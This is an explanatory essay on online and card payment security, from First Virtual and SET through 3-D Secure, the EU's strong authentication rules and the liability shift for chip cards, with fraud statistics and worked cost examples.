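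Because of this rule, bank figures make online fraud look smaller than it was. Visa reported that fraud cost 0.06% of its $724 billion in transactions in 1999, and that internet, telephone and mail orders accounted for only 0.01%. American Banker cites some estimates that internet merchants were losing between 1% and 6% of their sales to fraud.

To illustrate the effect of losses of that size, suppose a merchant pays $80 for an item and sells it for $100. It earns $20 on a normal sale, and on a fraudulent one it loses the $80 item and a $15 fee. If 1% of orders are fraudulent, its average profit per order is $18.85, and at 6% it is $13.10. A merchant that pays $95 for the same item earns only $5 on a normal sale. It averages a profit of $3.85 per order at 1% fraud, but a loss of $1.90 at 6%.

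Most shops could therefore afford to bear the buyers' risk, but some with thin margins could not. Bohm and colleagues worried that chargebacks would increasingly hold back sales of downloads and other online services, which have no delivery address to check. Online retail as a whole kept growing for the next two decades, so merchants evidently coped, although sales figures leave out the shops that never opened because of the risk.

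### First Virtual's "yes", "no" or "fraud"

First Virtual Holdings, one of the rival payment systems of 1994, shows how far a business could get on these rules without encrypting its customers' purchases. Its service went live on 15 October 1994. Borenstein, Ferguson and colleagues, in *Perils and Pitfalls of Practical CyberCommerce*, the company's own account of its first year, explain how it worked:

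1. The buyer opened an account and gave a card number in an automated telephone call. First Virtual issued an account code, called a VirtualPIN, and never sent the card number over the internet.
2. To buy something, the buyer gave the seller the VirtualPIN, on a web page or by email.
3. The seller passed the code and the details of the sale to First Virtual.
4. First Virtual looked up the buyer's email address and sent a message asking the buyer to confirm the purchase.
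5. The buyer answered "yes", "no" or "fraud", and First Virtual charged the card only after a "yes".

A thief who overheard a VirtualPIN also had to intercept and answer the confirmation email sent to the victim. *Paying through the Net* (Garfinkel, 1996) relays an account from First Virtual's chairman, Lee Stein, of a student who lost a wallet with a VirtualPIN inside. When someone tried to use the code, the student answered "fraud", and First Virtual traced the culprit. But Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed out that a dishonest merchant could intercept the confirmation messages and answer them itself, or collect VirtualPINs and submit charges too small for most people to query.

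The founders reported that users and transactions had doubled every six weeks and that fraud was low enough to excite their banking partners, though they gave no rate. Stein told Garfinkel that chargebacks were 0.02% for the year. One customer, Wesley Hildebrandt, had never worried about security because he expected the card company to cover nearly all of any loss. His reasoning fits the liability account, even though card companies usually charged merchants for the losses.

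All of these figures came from the company, and its later ones show much slower growth. Doubling every six weeks for a year multiplies a user base about 400 times, which is only possible from a tiny start. In January 1996 First Virtual claimed 84,000 users and 4,000 new ones a week, a pace that would take 21 weeks to double the total. American Banker's *First Virtual Goes Off-Line To Secure On-Line Payments* reported that it had 180,000 users and had processed 260,000 transactions by the end of September. Huff and Wade's *First Virtual Holdings Incorporated* (1999) gave totals of 240,000 users and 430,000 transactions a year later, so the average registered user made less than one purchase in that year.

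The low fraud rate was also partly due to what First Virtual sold. In its first year the service handled only information, such as software, newsletters and pictures, because the founders thought sellers of physical goods faced a far higher risk of loss. James O'Toole, who sold scans of paintings through the service, told Garfinkel that he lost almost nothing when a buyer downloaded one and refused to pay. Stolen jewelry and electronics are easier to resell and more expensive to replace, so First Virtual's record is weak evidence of how well its system would have worked for a department store.

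In 1997 First Virtual lost $15.9 million on revenue of $1.45 million. It stopped promoting the VirtualPIN, and the Gartner analyst Geri Spieler told American Banker that consumers did not seem "spooked" about giving out a card number online (*First Virtual Struggling to Stay Afloat*). In mid-1998 First Virtual left the payments business and encouraged its 2,000 active merchants and 60,000 active consumers to move to CyberCash, a rival that used encryption (*With First Virtual's Exit, Cybercash Eyes Surge in Web Payment Business*, American Banker).

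CyberCash went bankrupt in 2001. By then, according to American Banker's *Web Space Raiders Challenged Cards and Lost*, shoppers were typing ordinary card numbers into web pages, usually over SSL. The special payment systems had proved cumbersome and unnecessary.

First Virtual's system protected card numbers better than SSL in one important way, because merchants never received them and so could not lose them to hackers. But shoppers had little reason to make an extra effort for that protection. In the first section's invented example, a shopper with a $50 liability cap and a 1% chance of fraud expects to lose 50 cents per purchase. A system that abolished fraud would save that shopper only 50 cents per purchase, and First Virtual charged a $2 fee and required a phone call and an email reply. Another Gartner analyst, Ira Morrow, complained that it "requires premeditation" and offered few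 shops. First Virtual appears to have failed because it was inconvenient and had too few shops, not because thieves defeated it.

### Familiar names and held-back money

Surveys suggest that people cared who guaranteed a payment as well as how it was sent. A University at Buffalo press release, *Study Shows Perceived Risk of Online Credit Purchases Linked to Trust, Familiarity* (Ghosen, 2002), describes an analysis by A. F. Salam, H. R. Rao and C. Carl Pegels of about 4,000 responses to a Georgia Tech web survey. Respondents trusted banks and credit card companies more than internet malls, cheque-clearing companies and digital banks. The researchers concluded that merchants could reduce perceived risk by having a familiar institution guarantee the sale. Their paper, *Consumer-perceived risk in E-Commerce transactions* (2003), also found that perceived risk fell as economic incentives grew,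 so a low enough price could make the same website seem safer.

The finding may help explain why an ordinary Visa card beat a start-up's account code. But the survey recorded what people said about trust, not what they bought, and the Wharton panel had found that stated security worries did not predict who bought online.

Delaying payment to the seller can also win buyers' trust. Under *escrow*, a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive, and with cash on delivery the buyer pays at the door. Both protect the buyer against a seller who takes the money and sends nothing, which encryption cannot do. First Virtual protected itself in a similar way, by paying small sellers only after 90 days, the time limit for reversing a card charge. It could therefore let anyone with $10 and a credit card open a shop without a credit check.

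In some countries, card law protected buyers against bad sellers even after they had paid. In Britain, the Consumer Credit Act made the card issuer jointly liable with the merchant for many credit card purchases, so a customer whose goods never came could claim from the bank. John Bridgeman, the head of the UK's Office of Fair Trading, told a roundtable in 1996 that seven countries had broadly similar laws. France treated card payments as irrevocable and allowed chargebacks only for billing and merchant errors. OECD's *Consumer Redress in the Global Marketplace* (1996) records Bridgeman's view that cross-border shopping would reach its potential only if buyers had confidence, and that redress was an important part of that confidence.

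If buyers came online because they could reverse payments, French shoppers should have been slower to do so than British ones. That comparison would be a good test of the liability account, but internet sales in 1996 were still a small part of distance selling, and the two countries differed in many other ways. Merchants will also accept only so much buyer protection. Jean-Pierre Camelot of the French bank card association warned the roundtable that some European merchants might refuse cards from countries where customers could contest payments.

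### Liability against encryption

In the value model, encryption lowers a shopper's perceived chance of loss, and a liability rule lowers the share of any loss that the shopper bears, so each is worth less once the other is in place. A shopper who knows that this share is zero gains only privacy from encryption, while one who has never heard of the rule could gain a lot.

Liability rules can only reassure people who know about them, and many shoppers seem not to have known how they were protected. In GVU's 1996 survey, people were almost twice as favourable to ordering by phone as to emailing a card number, although the merchant bore the fraud risk in both cases. Some of the gap may reflect the hassle of disputing a bill, or fear that the number would be misused repeatedly. Bohm and colleagues thought that few people understood what the rules for remote payments implied. In 2000, American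 Express said that 34% of its Australian cardholders would not buy online because of security concerns (Aldred, 2000, *Amex Protects E-Commerce Payments*). It responded by explaining that its existing fraud protection also covered online shopping.

SET, the card networks' attempt to have shoppers sign their orders digitally, failed. On paper it was more secure than SSL because it could keep card numbers away from merchants. However, it put purchases under the rules for cards used in person, which in many countries took away the buyer's ability to reverse a payment. Anderson thought customers "would have been insane to use SET". Its failure doesn't isolate the effect of liability rules, because SET also required a large download and a tedious registration.

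Anderson also wrote in 2001 that nobody had confirmed a case of a thief stealing card numbers by eavesdropping on internet traffic. SSL may have prevented such thefts, or eavesdropping may never have been worth the trouble. The experience of early shops that sold without encryption fits the second explanation, but those shops were too small to attract serious thieves.

Encryption may have mattered more to the companies that paid for fraud than to shoppers. Borenstein and colleagues imagined a criminal who could read millions of card numbers in transit and used each one only once. Banks usually trace fraud by spotting patterns of misuse on stolen cards, and this criminal would leave almost none. First Virtual's founders, who had an interest in this scenario, used it to argue against sending card numbers over the internet even in encrypted form. It is an even stronger argument against sending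 them unencrypted. Banks and merchants could afford to promise refunds only while fraud stayed rare, so even shoppers who relied entirely on that promise may have depended on SSL.

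## Extra identity checks at online checkout

Neither SSL nor liability rules let a shop confirm who is typing in a card number. Card networks first tried to solve this problem with software on the shopper's computer, and later with a password page from the shopper's bank. Since 2009, regulators in India and then Europe have required a second proof of identity for most online card payments. Unlike SSL, these checks add a step for customers just before they pay, so their history shows how much inconvenience shoppers and merchants will accept to reduce fraud.

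### Wallets, certificates and SET

Visa and MasterCard were developing rival standards for online card payments until early 1996, when they agreed to write one together with IBM, Microsoft, Netscape and others. They called it Secure Electronic Transaction, or SET, and finished version 1.0 in the summer of 1997. Roberts (1998), in *On your mark, get SET, wait!*, reported the sales pitch that people already shopping online were early adopters and everyone else was still uneasy about card security. Alan Glass of MasterCard applied the precondition claim to proof of identity, telling Roberts that "authentication and strong encryption are absolutely necessary to make people comfortable" with online shopping as it expanded.

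Shoppers had to register before they could buy anything. As Jarupunphol and Mitchell, in *Implementation Aspects of SET/EMV*, explain, the shopper's computer created a public key and a private key and sent the public one to the bank that had issued the card. The bank signed it and returned a certificate. The private key stayed on the computer in an electronic wallet, a program that usually asked for a password. Each purchase then went through these steps, which the same researchers describe in *The Future of SET*:

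1. The wallet and the shop exchange identities.
2. The wallet splits the purchase into an order, which lists the goods, and a payment instruction, which contains the card details. It encrypts the order with the merchant's public key and the payment instruction with the public key of the merchant's bank.
3. The wallet signs both parts and sends them to the merchant.
4. The merchant decrypts the order and forwards the payment instruction, still encrypted, to its bank.
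5. The merchant's bank decrypts the payment instruction, asks the card issuer for approval and tells the merchant the answer.

The signature links the order to the payment instruction. The wallet computes a short digital fingerprint of each, joins the two fingerprints, and signs a fingerprint of the result. The merchant gets the order and the payment's fingerprint, which is enough to check the signature but not to recover the card number. The bank gets the payment instruction and the order's fingerprint, so it can check the signature without learning what the customer bought. If a dishonest merchant changed the order or attached the payment to a different one, the fingerprints would no longer match.

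A hacker who broke into the server of a merchant using SET would have found no usable card numbers, and a thief with only a card number could not have paid without the cardholder's wallet software. SSL does not stop hackers from stealing card numbers stored on a merchant's server, or thieves from paying with stolen numbers.

The early products often failed to work together. In Chase Manhattan's first pilot, 25 employees used IBM wallets to buy from Wal-Mart, whose SET software came from another company. Leslie Wollin, who ran cardholder services at Chase, told Roberts the bank had discovered that "SET compliance doesn't make you interoperable". Chase also had no way to help a customer whose payment failed, because the fault could be in the wallet, the shop's software, the merchant's bank or the customer's modem. A transaction needed eight to twelve cryptographic calculations and could take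 90 seconds. Customers could use the wallet only on their own computers.

Faster computers and better software could have fixed much of this, but nobody wanted to invest first. Wal-Mart's Robert Davis said consumers needed wallets and certificates before merchants would offer SET. In *Get ready, SET, wait*, David found the same standoff in Australia. Three of the four big banks had built SET systems, but only ANZ was using its system. Westpac saw no demand from cardholders or merchants, and National Australia Bank was waiting for a critical mass. Merchants said there would be no demand until the banks supported SET.

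The card networks gave merchants a reason to join by promising to treat SET purchases like purchases in a shop, which meant lower fees and protection from some chargebacks. But a merchant got these benefits only when customers had wallets, and customers had little reason to get one because they already bore almost none of the cost of fraud. The bookseller Dymocks told David that it had seen very few chargebacks and would rather accept a little risk than put hurdles in front of customers.

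In *Failures of SET Implementation*, Jarupunphol and Mitchell blame the designers for pursuing the highest possible security and overlooking ease of use. They argue that ordinary users already found online ordering difficult and could not reasonably be expected to register for a certificate and install a wallet. They still expected some system like SET to succeed eventually, and suggested that governments or trade bodies might require it. They also relay a claim from SETCo, the body that managed the standard, that the number of users had more than tripled since 1998, but this growth is hard to judge without the starting number.

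According to Roberts, Americans bought about $2 billion of goods over the web in 1997, and some analysts expected $20 billion within five years. SET's supporters argued that growth on this scale needed stronger protection. Official figures, though compiled differently, show online sales nearly reaching $20 billion by 1999, almost entirely without SET. The cautious majority were evidently willing to buy online without a way for shops to verify their identity.

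### A password page from the bank

Visa then proposed a variant called 3D SET, which moved the customer's certificate from the home computer to a server at the bank. Its successor, 3-D Secure, dropped customer certificates. The name refers to three domains: the card issuer, the merchant and its bank, and the payment network between them. Visa marketed the system as Verified by Visa, and MasterCard as SecureCode.

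In the original version, a customer typed in a card number as usual. The merchant passed it to the card network, which returned the address of a page for the merchant to display. The customer entered a password on that page, which usually belonged to a contractor working for the issuer. If the password was correct, the merchant received a code to submit to its bank with the payment.

Merchants who used the system became much less likely to lose money on disputed payments, because the loss moved to the card issuer. Murdoch and Anderson argue in their 2010 Cambridge paper, *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode*, that this explains the system's success. Competing login systems such as OpenID were better engineered, but nobody compensated a business that relied on them and suffered a loss. By 2010, Verified by Visa alone had 250 million users. Anderson complained that it was becoming hard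 to shop online without the system, in a summary that Schneier republished in *Online Credit/Debit Card Security Failure*.

Murdoch and Anderson considered it a textbook example of how not to design authentication:

- The password box appeared inside the shop's page or in a pop-up with no address bar, so customers could not check who was asking. When one of the researchers reported the box to his bank, the bank wrongly told him it was a phishing site.
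- Many banks let customers choose a password in the middle of their first purchase, after a weak check such as a date of birth. Criminals copied the sign-up form to collect bank details. One bank's form even asked for the PIN that customers used at cash machines.
- Customers accepted new terms when they set a password. Royal Bank of Scotland's terms made them "financially responsible for all uses of RBS Secure".

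The last problem is that liability moved from the merchant to the bank, and the bank's terms could then move it to the customer, reversing the protection that had made card shopping low-risk for consumers. In the value model, a check with such terms lowers the chance of a loss but raises the customer's share of any loss, so it can leave an honest shopper worse off even if total fraud falls.

Murdoch and Anderson wanted banks to show customers the amount and merchant for each payment and ask for a code to approve it. Murdoch worked part-time for Cronto, which sold this kind of technology. But European law later adopted a similar idea, which suggests that the recommendation had merit beyond his employer's interest.

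### When a check costs more than it saves

The main drawback of 3-D Secure for merchants was that some customers gave up before paying. The design consultancy cxpartners reported in *Verified by Visa and Mastercard SecureCode are broken* that the system had reduced the share of its clients' visitors who completed a purchase. The firm earns money by redesigning websites, so it had a reason to stress the problem. Shops had worried about this since the days of SET, when one merchant told David that the drop-off rate for long forms was "enormous".

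Losing even a small share of customers can cancel the benefit of an extra check, as an invented example shows. A shop receives 1,000 orders of $100 each and earns a 20% margin, or $20 an order. Five of the orders (0.5%) are fraudulent, and each fraud costs the shop $80 in goods and $20 in fees and staff time. A check that stops all five saves $500. If it also drives away 5% of buyers, the shop loses 50 sales and $1,000 of profit. The shop breaks even if the check drives away 25 buyers, or 2.5%.

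The break-even share of lost buyers equals the fraud rate times the loss per fraud, divided by the profit per sale. The table applies this formula to other shops, still assuming $100 orders and $20 of fees and staff time per fraud.

| Shop | Fraud rate | Profit per sale | Loss per fraud | Saved per 1,000 orders | Break-even share of buyers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop above | 0.5% | $20 | $100 | $500 | 2.5% |
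| Thin margins | 0.5% | $5 | $115 | $575 | 11.5% |
| High margins | 0.5% | $80 | $40 | $200 | 0.25% |
| The shop above, with less fraud | 0.1% | $20 | $100 | $100 | 0.5% |

A shop with thin margins should accept a fairly intrusive check, while a shop with high margins should avoid almost any check. The better a shop already is at spotting fraud, the less hassle it can justify adding.

Once liability moves to the card issuer, the issuer rather than the merchant weighs fraud against lost sales. Suppose the issuer refunds $100 for each of the five frauds and earns 30 cents on every purchase. A check that stops the fraud saves the issuer $500, and losing 50 sales costs it only $15. The issuer would impose the check, even though the merchant would lose $1,000 of profit. Issuers have some reason to hold back, since annoyed customers can switch to another card, but they lose much less than the merchant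 does from an abandoned purchase.

### Making the check compulsory

A merchant that adds a check on its own can also lose customers to competitors that don't have one. A legal mandate removes much of this disadvantage by applying to every shop in the country. It also ends the kind of standoff that stopped SET.

India introduced such a rule early. The Reserve Bank of India's *Credit/Debit Card transactions* (2009), a central bank circular dated 18 February, required banks to add a check based on information not visible on the card. The rule applied to all online card payments from 1 August 2009, and to automated telephone payments from January 2011. CCAvenue, an Indian payment company, told merchants in *RBI Enforces Online Security Measures* (2009) that customers would now need their Verified by Visa or SecureCode password to complete a purchase. India thus made this system compulsory a few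 months before Murdoch and Anderson criticized it.

A month before the rule took effect, Pahwa (2009), in *Indian E-Commerce Braces For Changes In Credit Card Verification Norms*, warned online shops to prepare for a lull in sales. This was a forecast, so it is not evidence that sales fell.

Five years later, questions from an association of radio taxi companies led the central bank to clarify the rule. According to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2014), the bank confirmed that the check applied to all Indian-card payments between Indian residents, and that an Indian bank had to settle these payments in rupees. The settlement requirement suggests that some businesses had been processing payments abroad to avoid the check. If so, they found the check more burdensome than processing payments abroad.

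The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, or PSD2, requires *strong customer authentication*, in which the payer proves their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, this must produce a code that is valid only for the stated amount and recipient. A thief who intercepts the code can't use it for a larger payment or a different shop, which was much of what Murdoch and Anderson had asked for. The rule took effect in September 2019, but regulators delayed enforcement for online card payments until the end of 2020 or later.

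Legislators also recognized that checking every purchase would be excessive. Banks and payment companies may skip the check for small purchases, repeated payments of the same kind, recipients the customer has marked as trusted, and online payments of up to €500 that an analysis rates as low-risk. Only companies with low fraud rates may use the last exemption. A payment company that uses any exemption is liable if the payment turns out to be unauthorized.

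### Approving low-risk payments without a challenge

The first version of 3-D Secure was poorly suited to selective checks because the merchant told the issuer little about the purchase. The card networks' joint standards body, EMVCo, published 3-D Secure 2 in 2016. It works as follows:

1. When the customer pays, the merchant sends the issuer the card number and the amount, along with details such as the delivery address, the customer's device and the age of their account with the shop.
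2. The issuer's software compares these details with the cardholder's past purchases and with known patterns of fraud, and estimates the risk.
3. If the risk is low, the issuer approves the customer's identity without asking for anything. The industry calls this a *frictionless* approval.
4. If the risk is higher, the issuer presents a *challenge*, typically a request to approve the payment in the bank's app or to type a code sent by text message.
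5. The merchant receives proof of the result and attaches it to the payment request.

Suppose the issuer can identify the riskiest 200 of the invented shop's 1,000 orders, and these include four of the five frauds. If the check still drives away 5% of the buyers who see it, the shop loses 10 buyers and $200 of profit, but fraud falls by $400. The shop ends up $200 better off, whereas checking everyone left it $500 worse off. The improvement comes entirely from choosing whom to check.

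French data suggest that issuers can choose well which payments to approve without a challenge. The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement, the official body that monitors payment fraud in France, gives fraud rates for domestic online card payments in its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). In 2025, fraud accounted for 0.06% of the value of payments that passed a 3-D Secure challenge, but only 0.03% of the value of those that went through 3-D Secure without one.

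Payments that used neither 3-D Secure nor strong authentication had a fraud rate of 0.13%, down from 0.18% a year earlier. Well over half of these payments by value were ones that merchants start themselves, such as subscriptions and deferred charges. These need a full check only when the customer first agrees to them. An AI agent with standing permission to buy things could pay in a similar way. The Observatoire plans to study the security of purchases through AI agents in its 2026–27 programme.

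Exemptions look less precise for Europe as a whole. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, online card payments that banks exempted as low-risk had a fraud rate of 0.08% in the second half of 2024. The rate for all online and other remote card payments that year was 0.091%. One possible reason is that payment companies can also use the low-risk exemption outside 3-D Secure, where the issuer has less information. This fits the French observatory's finding that exemptions worked when they relied on 3-D Secure.

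### Fraud after the European rule

In 2024, card payments within the European Economic Area made without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those made with it. For payments to merchants outside the area, where strong authentication may not be required, those made without it had three times the fraud rate by value. Overall, fraud was about seventeen times as common on payments outside the area as on domestic ones.

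These gaps overstate the effect of the check. International payments were riskier long before PSD2, and the unchecked payments differ from the checked ones in other ways. Such comparisons can be misleading. In the same report, bank transfers with strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than those without it, probably because banks skip the check on low-risk transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts.

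In France, the fraud rate on online card payments, including purchases from foreign sites, was 0.124% in 2025. That is half the rate in 2020, when banks and shops were introducing the new checks. The Observatoire credits part of the latest fall to its own plan, begun in June 2024, which targets payments outside 3-D Secure, so it is partly judging its own policy. Still, a fall of half over five years is hard to explain without the checks.

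The EBA and ECB have complete Europe-wide figures only from 2022, after the main change. The fraud rate on all card payments was 0.026% in the first half of that year and 0.031% in the second half of 2024, so the rule hasn't produced a continuing decline. Total card fraud rose by 4% in 2024, to €1.3 billion. Online and other remote payments made up about 28% of the value of card payments and 83% of the fraud.

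Fraudsters have also moved to payments that customers approve themselves. Typically, a caller claims to work for the victim's bank and persuades them to authorize a transfer. French losses from such manipulation, estimated from fraud on strongly authenticated card payments and online bank transfers, rose from €269 million in 2021 to €516 million in 2025. Transfers account for most of the increase. Losses on strongly authenticated card payments have stayed at about €140 million since 2023, even though people made more of these payments.

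In announcing the European report, the EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still works against the types of fraud it was designed for, but that manipulation of payers needs new defences. Strong authentication can confirm that the right person is paying, but not whether someone has deceived that person. The card data fit the EBA's conclusion, with manipulation causing only about 9% of remote card fraud by value in 2024.

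People who are deceived usually bear the loss. Users bore about 85% of losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, compared with 38% for cards. The card figure ranged from 12% to more than 87% across countries. Murdoch and Anderson's worry that authentication would shift losses onto customers therefore remains relevant, although these figures don't show how much of the burden the checks caused.

### Abandoned and completed purchases

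The available figures on failed checks come from companies that sell payment security. Ravelin's *Global Payments Report 2026* found that in Europe, between January and July 2025, 83% of attempts to use 3-D Secure succeeded and customers passed 75% of challenges, up from 82% and 73% a year earlier. Arcot (2026), which runs 3-D Secure for card issuers, reported that in February 2026 issuers approved 58.5% of payments without a challenge and challenged 39.1%. Customers passed 79.5% of those challenges, so about 8% of all attempts failed at the challenge.

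Not all of these failures were lost sales. The check correctly stopped some thieves, and some honest customers tried again or paid another way. But at the French fraud rate of 0.13% for unchecked payments, the check only breaks even for the invented shop with a $20 margin if it drives away 0.65% of buyers. If one in twelve of Arcot's failures was an honest customer who never came back, the check would cost this shop more than it saved. This calculation is only a rough guide because it combines figures from different markets, but it shows why merchants and banks can disagree about whether the same success rate is good enough.

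Lost sales at individual shops don't necessarily mean a smaller market, because a shopper who fails a check may buy the same item elsewhere. In the EBA and ECB figures, the remote share of card spending rose from 22% in the first half of 2022 to 28% in the second half of 2024, while the European rule was in force. Online shopping might have grown faster without the checks, but the rule did not stop people from moving their spending online.

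## Chip cards and the fraud liability shift

In the mid-2000s, while banks were still trying to identify online shoppers, they were replacing the cards people used in shops. The new cards carried a chip that followed a standard called EMV, named after Europay, MasterCard and Visa, which developed it. Shops had to buy new terminals to read the chips, and many were slow to do so. The card networks pressed them to switch by changing who paid for fraud.

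### How a chip defeats a copied card

The magnetic stripe on the back of a card stores the card number, the expiry date and a few other details. The terminal reads the same data at every swipe. A thief who records the data once, for example with a device hidden in the card slot of a cash machine, can write it onto a blank card. The bank can't tell the copy from the original.

A chip holds a secret key that never leaves the card, and the bank that issued the card can use the same key. A payment then works as follows:

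1. The terminal sends the chip the amount, the date and a random number.
2. The chip combines these with the key to produce a code.
3. The terminal passes the code and the payment details to the bank.
4. The bank does the same calculation and rejects the payment if its code is different.

In a simplified version, the key is 37, and the chip makes a code by multiplying the key by the random number and adding the amount. For a $20 payment and the random number 81, the code is 3,017. A thief who records that code can't use it for a $20 payment in the next shop, because the terminal there picks another number, say 54, and the bank expects 2,018. Anyone who saw the code, the random number and the amount could calculate the key from this formula, so real chips use ciphers that prevent it.

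None of this helps with an online purchase, where no terminal reads the chip. The buyer types in the card number and expiry date, which are the same every time. 3-D Secure is meant to fill that gap. The chip also can't show who is holding the card, so many countries combined it with a PIN to prevent a thief from simply using a stolen card. American credit cards relied on a signature instead, which the card networks stopped requiring in 2018.

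### Making the slower side pay

Chip cards could have stalled as SET did, with banks and shops each waiting for the other. The *liability shift* gave both a reason to act. Before a set date, the issuing bank generally paid when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop. After it, the shop paid if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop had no terminal to read it. Otherwise the bank generally still paid.

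A bank could therefore shed some of its fraud losses by issuing chip cards, whatever the shops did. Once customers had the cards, shops could avoid the losses by installing chip terminals. The networks still accepted swiped payments, so shops could take cards without upgrading. Cardholders' liability stayed the same.

In Britain, the rule applied from 1 January 2005. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that most consumers already had a chip card, but fewer than half of almost 500 outlets surveyed that week were ready. Shoppers had to know their PINs from 14 February 2006, and the changeover was almost complete that year.

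The British rollout cost £1.1 billion, according to a news story reposted by the LCCSA, a London lawyers' association. Card fraud fell by about £65 million in 2005, and at that rate the investment would take 17 years to pay for itself. The true saving was probably larger, because losses had risen every year for the previous decade and would likely have risen again.

The United States followed ten years later, without a government mandate. The card networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that liability would shift on 1 October 2015. Most firms missed the deadline, according to eWeek's *EMV Liability Shift Still Leaves Missing Pieces*.

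Some of the delay was outside the merchants' control. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas 2018) explains that a new terminal could not process chip payments until it had passed a certification test. Small and medium-sized shops often had to wait for the test, and remained liable for fraud even though they had bought the equipment. Federal rules also required every debit card to work on at least two unaffiliated networks, and Visa and MasterCard did not begin licensing the chip software that made this possible until 2014. In July 2016 Visa gave merchants some relief by temporarily stopping banks from charging back counterfeit fraud of less than $25.

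The share of in-person payments made with chips nevertheless rose from less than 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, for both credit cards and ordinary debit cards, according to a briefing from the Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank.

Fuel pumps took longest. The networks first set the pumps' deadline for October 2017, then moved it to October 2020. Visa said that pumps needed specialized technology and that suppliers could not provide enough of it (ABA Banking Journal, 2016). The networks later extended the deadline to April 2021. Digital Transactions' *‘Tens of Thousands of Dollars’ in Fraud for Operators That Don’t Upgrade* reported estimates that even fairly small operators could lose tens of thousands of dollars per station each month if they missed the deadline.

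### What it cost to keep swiping

Hayashi and colleagues measured how the American shift affected merchants, using chargeback records from companies that process Visa and MasterCard payments. The records covered the year to September 2014 and the first year after the shift. Between those two periods, merchants' fraud losses rose from $1.02 to $6.88 for every $10,000 of in-person sales. The table shows how much the effect varied by type of business.

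| Type of merchant | Loss per $10,000 of in-person sales, before | Loss per $10,000 of swiped sales, after | Chip share of in-person sales, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department, big box and clothing stores | $1.41 | $25.43 | 32% |
| Grocery, food and drug stores | $0.51 | $12.56 | 46% |
| Travel | $3.25 | $8.96 | 18% |
| Gas stations | $1.31 | $5.29 | 1% |
| Restaurants | $0.98 | $2.99 | 13% |

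Merchants lost about two cents per $10,000 of chip payments. The bank was generally liable for fraud once both it and the merchant had upgraded, so this figure doesn't measure the total amount of fraud. Most of the rise in merchants' losses on swiped payments also came from the liability shift, because the underlying fraud rate on swipes did not increase in Federal Reserve data.

At these rates, a department store that swiped $1 million of sales a year would have lost about $2,500, and a restaurant with the same sales about $300. Department and grocery stores had the most to lose by waiting, and they adopted chips fastest. That fits the idea that firms buy security when they bear the losses from not having it. But these categories also include many large chains, and processors may have certified large merchants first, so size could explain some of the difference in adoption speed.

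The study's two samples came from overlapping but different sets of processors, which handled about 20% of such payments in the earlier period and 30% in the later one. A change in which merchants the data covered could therefore explain part of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain all of a sixfold increase.

Gas stations come closest to a natural experiment, because the liability rule initially exempted pumps. Losses rose at gas stations too, and Hayashi and colleagues suspected that thieves were exploiting the magnetic stripe while they still could. But the shops inside stations had an earlier deadline than the pumps, so the rule may have caused some of the increase.

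Before the liability shift reached fuel pumps, Visa published a comparison of payments at the pump and inside convenience stores, where the shift had already taken effect. Chips were used for 84% of payments inside and 6% at the pump. Counterfeit fraud fell by 46% in a year in the shops of fuel merchants that had adopted chips, and rose by 36% at pumps without them. The gap in adoption is too wide for customers' preferences to explain, since the same drivers paid in both places. The liability rule probably accounts for much of it, but pumps were also harder to upgrade.

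### Where the fraud went

The British figures below come from the payments association APACS, as reported by Pinsent Masons and the LCCSA, and from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The approximate figures are calculated from percentage changes that APACS published. None of the amounts are adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Counterfeit cards | Lost and stolen cards | Online, phone and mail order | All card fraud |
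|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £129.7m | £114.4m | about £151m | £504.8m |
| 2005 | £96.8m | about £89m | £183.2m | £439.4m |
| 2016 | £36.9m | £96.3m | £432.3m | £618.1m |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £109.8m | £423.5m | £594.9m |

Counterfeit fraud on British cards has almost disappeared, but it rose by 46% in 2007 and by another 18% in 2008, according to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*. The cards still had a magnetic stripe, and criminals copied it and used the copies in countries without chip terminals, including the United States. Chip and PIN had also given thieves more places to collect PINs, since customers now typed them in at shops as well as at cash machines.

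British losses on counterfeit cards fell by nearly two-thirds between 2016 and 2019, as American shops switched to chips. The protection therefore depended on other countries upgrading, and British banks could not control when they did.

According to Pinsent Masons, APACS said at the time that chip and PIN had pushed criminals online. Online, phone and mail-order fraud grew by 243% between 2001 and 2008, while online shopping grew by 524%. Losses per pound spent online seem to have fallen by nearly half, although the fraud figure also includes phone and mail orders. Much of the increase in fraud would probably have happened without chips, because people were shopping more online.

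American figures give better evidence that fraud moved. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports that in the first year of the liability shift, in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud stayed at about $13.50 for every $10,000 spent.

The rate of remote fraud also rose, from $15.45 per $10,000 in 2015 to $18.71 in 2016, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). If the rate had stayed the same, growth in remote spending would have added only about $0.4 billion to losses. The other $0.8 billion of the increase is almost exactly the amount by which in-person fraud fell. The match may be partly luck, as it rests on two years of data.

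Some people in the industry doubted that chip cards had pushed fraud online. American Banker's *Can we blame EMV for rising online fraud?* quotes an anonymous fraud expert who attributed the growth in remote fraud to new shopping habits and mobile wallets, and saw no sign that chips had stifled counterfeiting. New habits would explain higher total losses more easily than a higher loss rate, but new kinds of fraud could also raise the rate.

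The expert's point about counterfeiting has held up better. The Kansas City Fed briefing found that counterfeit debit card fraud on networks such as Visa and Mastercard fell from $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person payments in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, then rose to $9.10 in 2021. On networks that traditionally ask for a PIN, it had fallen to $1.70 by 2021. In France and Australia, the rate was about 10 cents.

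One likely reason is that American terminals still accept the stripe when a chip fails. Criminals put a damaged chip on a copied card, so the terminal reads the stripe instead. The upgrade therefore provides no more security than the least secure method that shops still accept.

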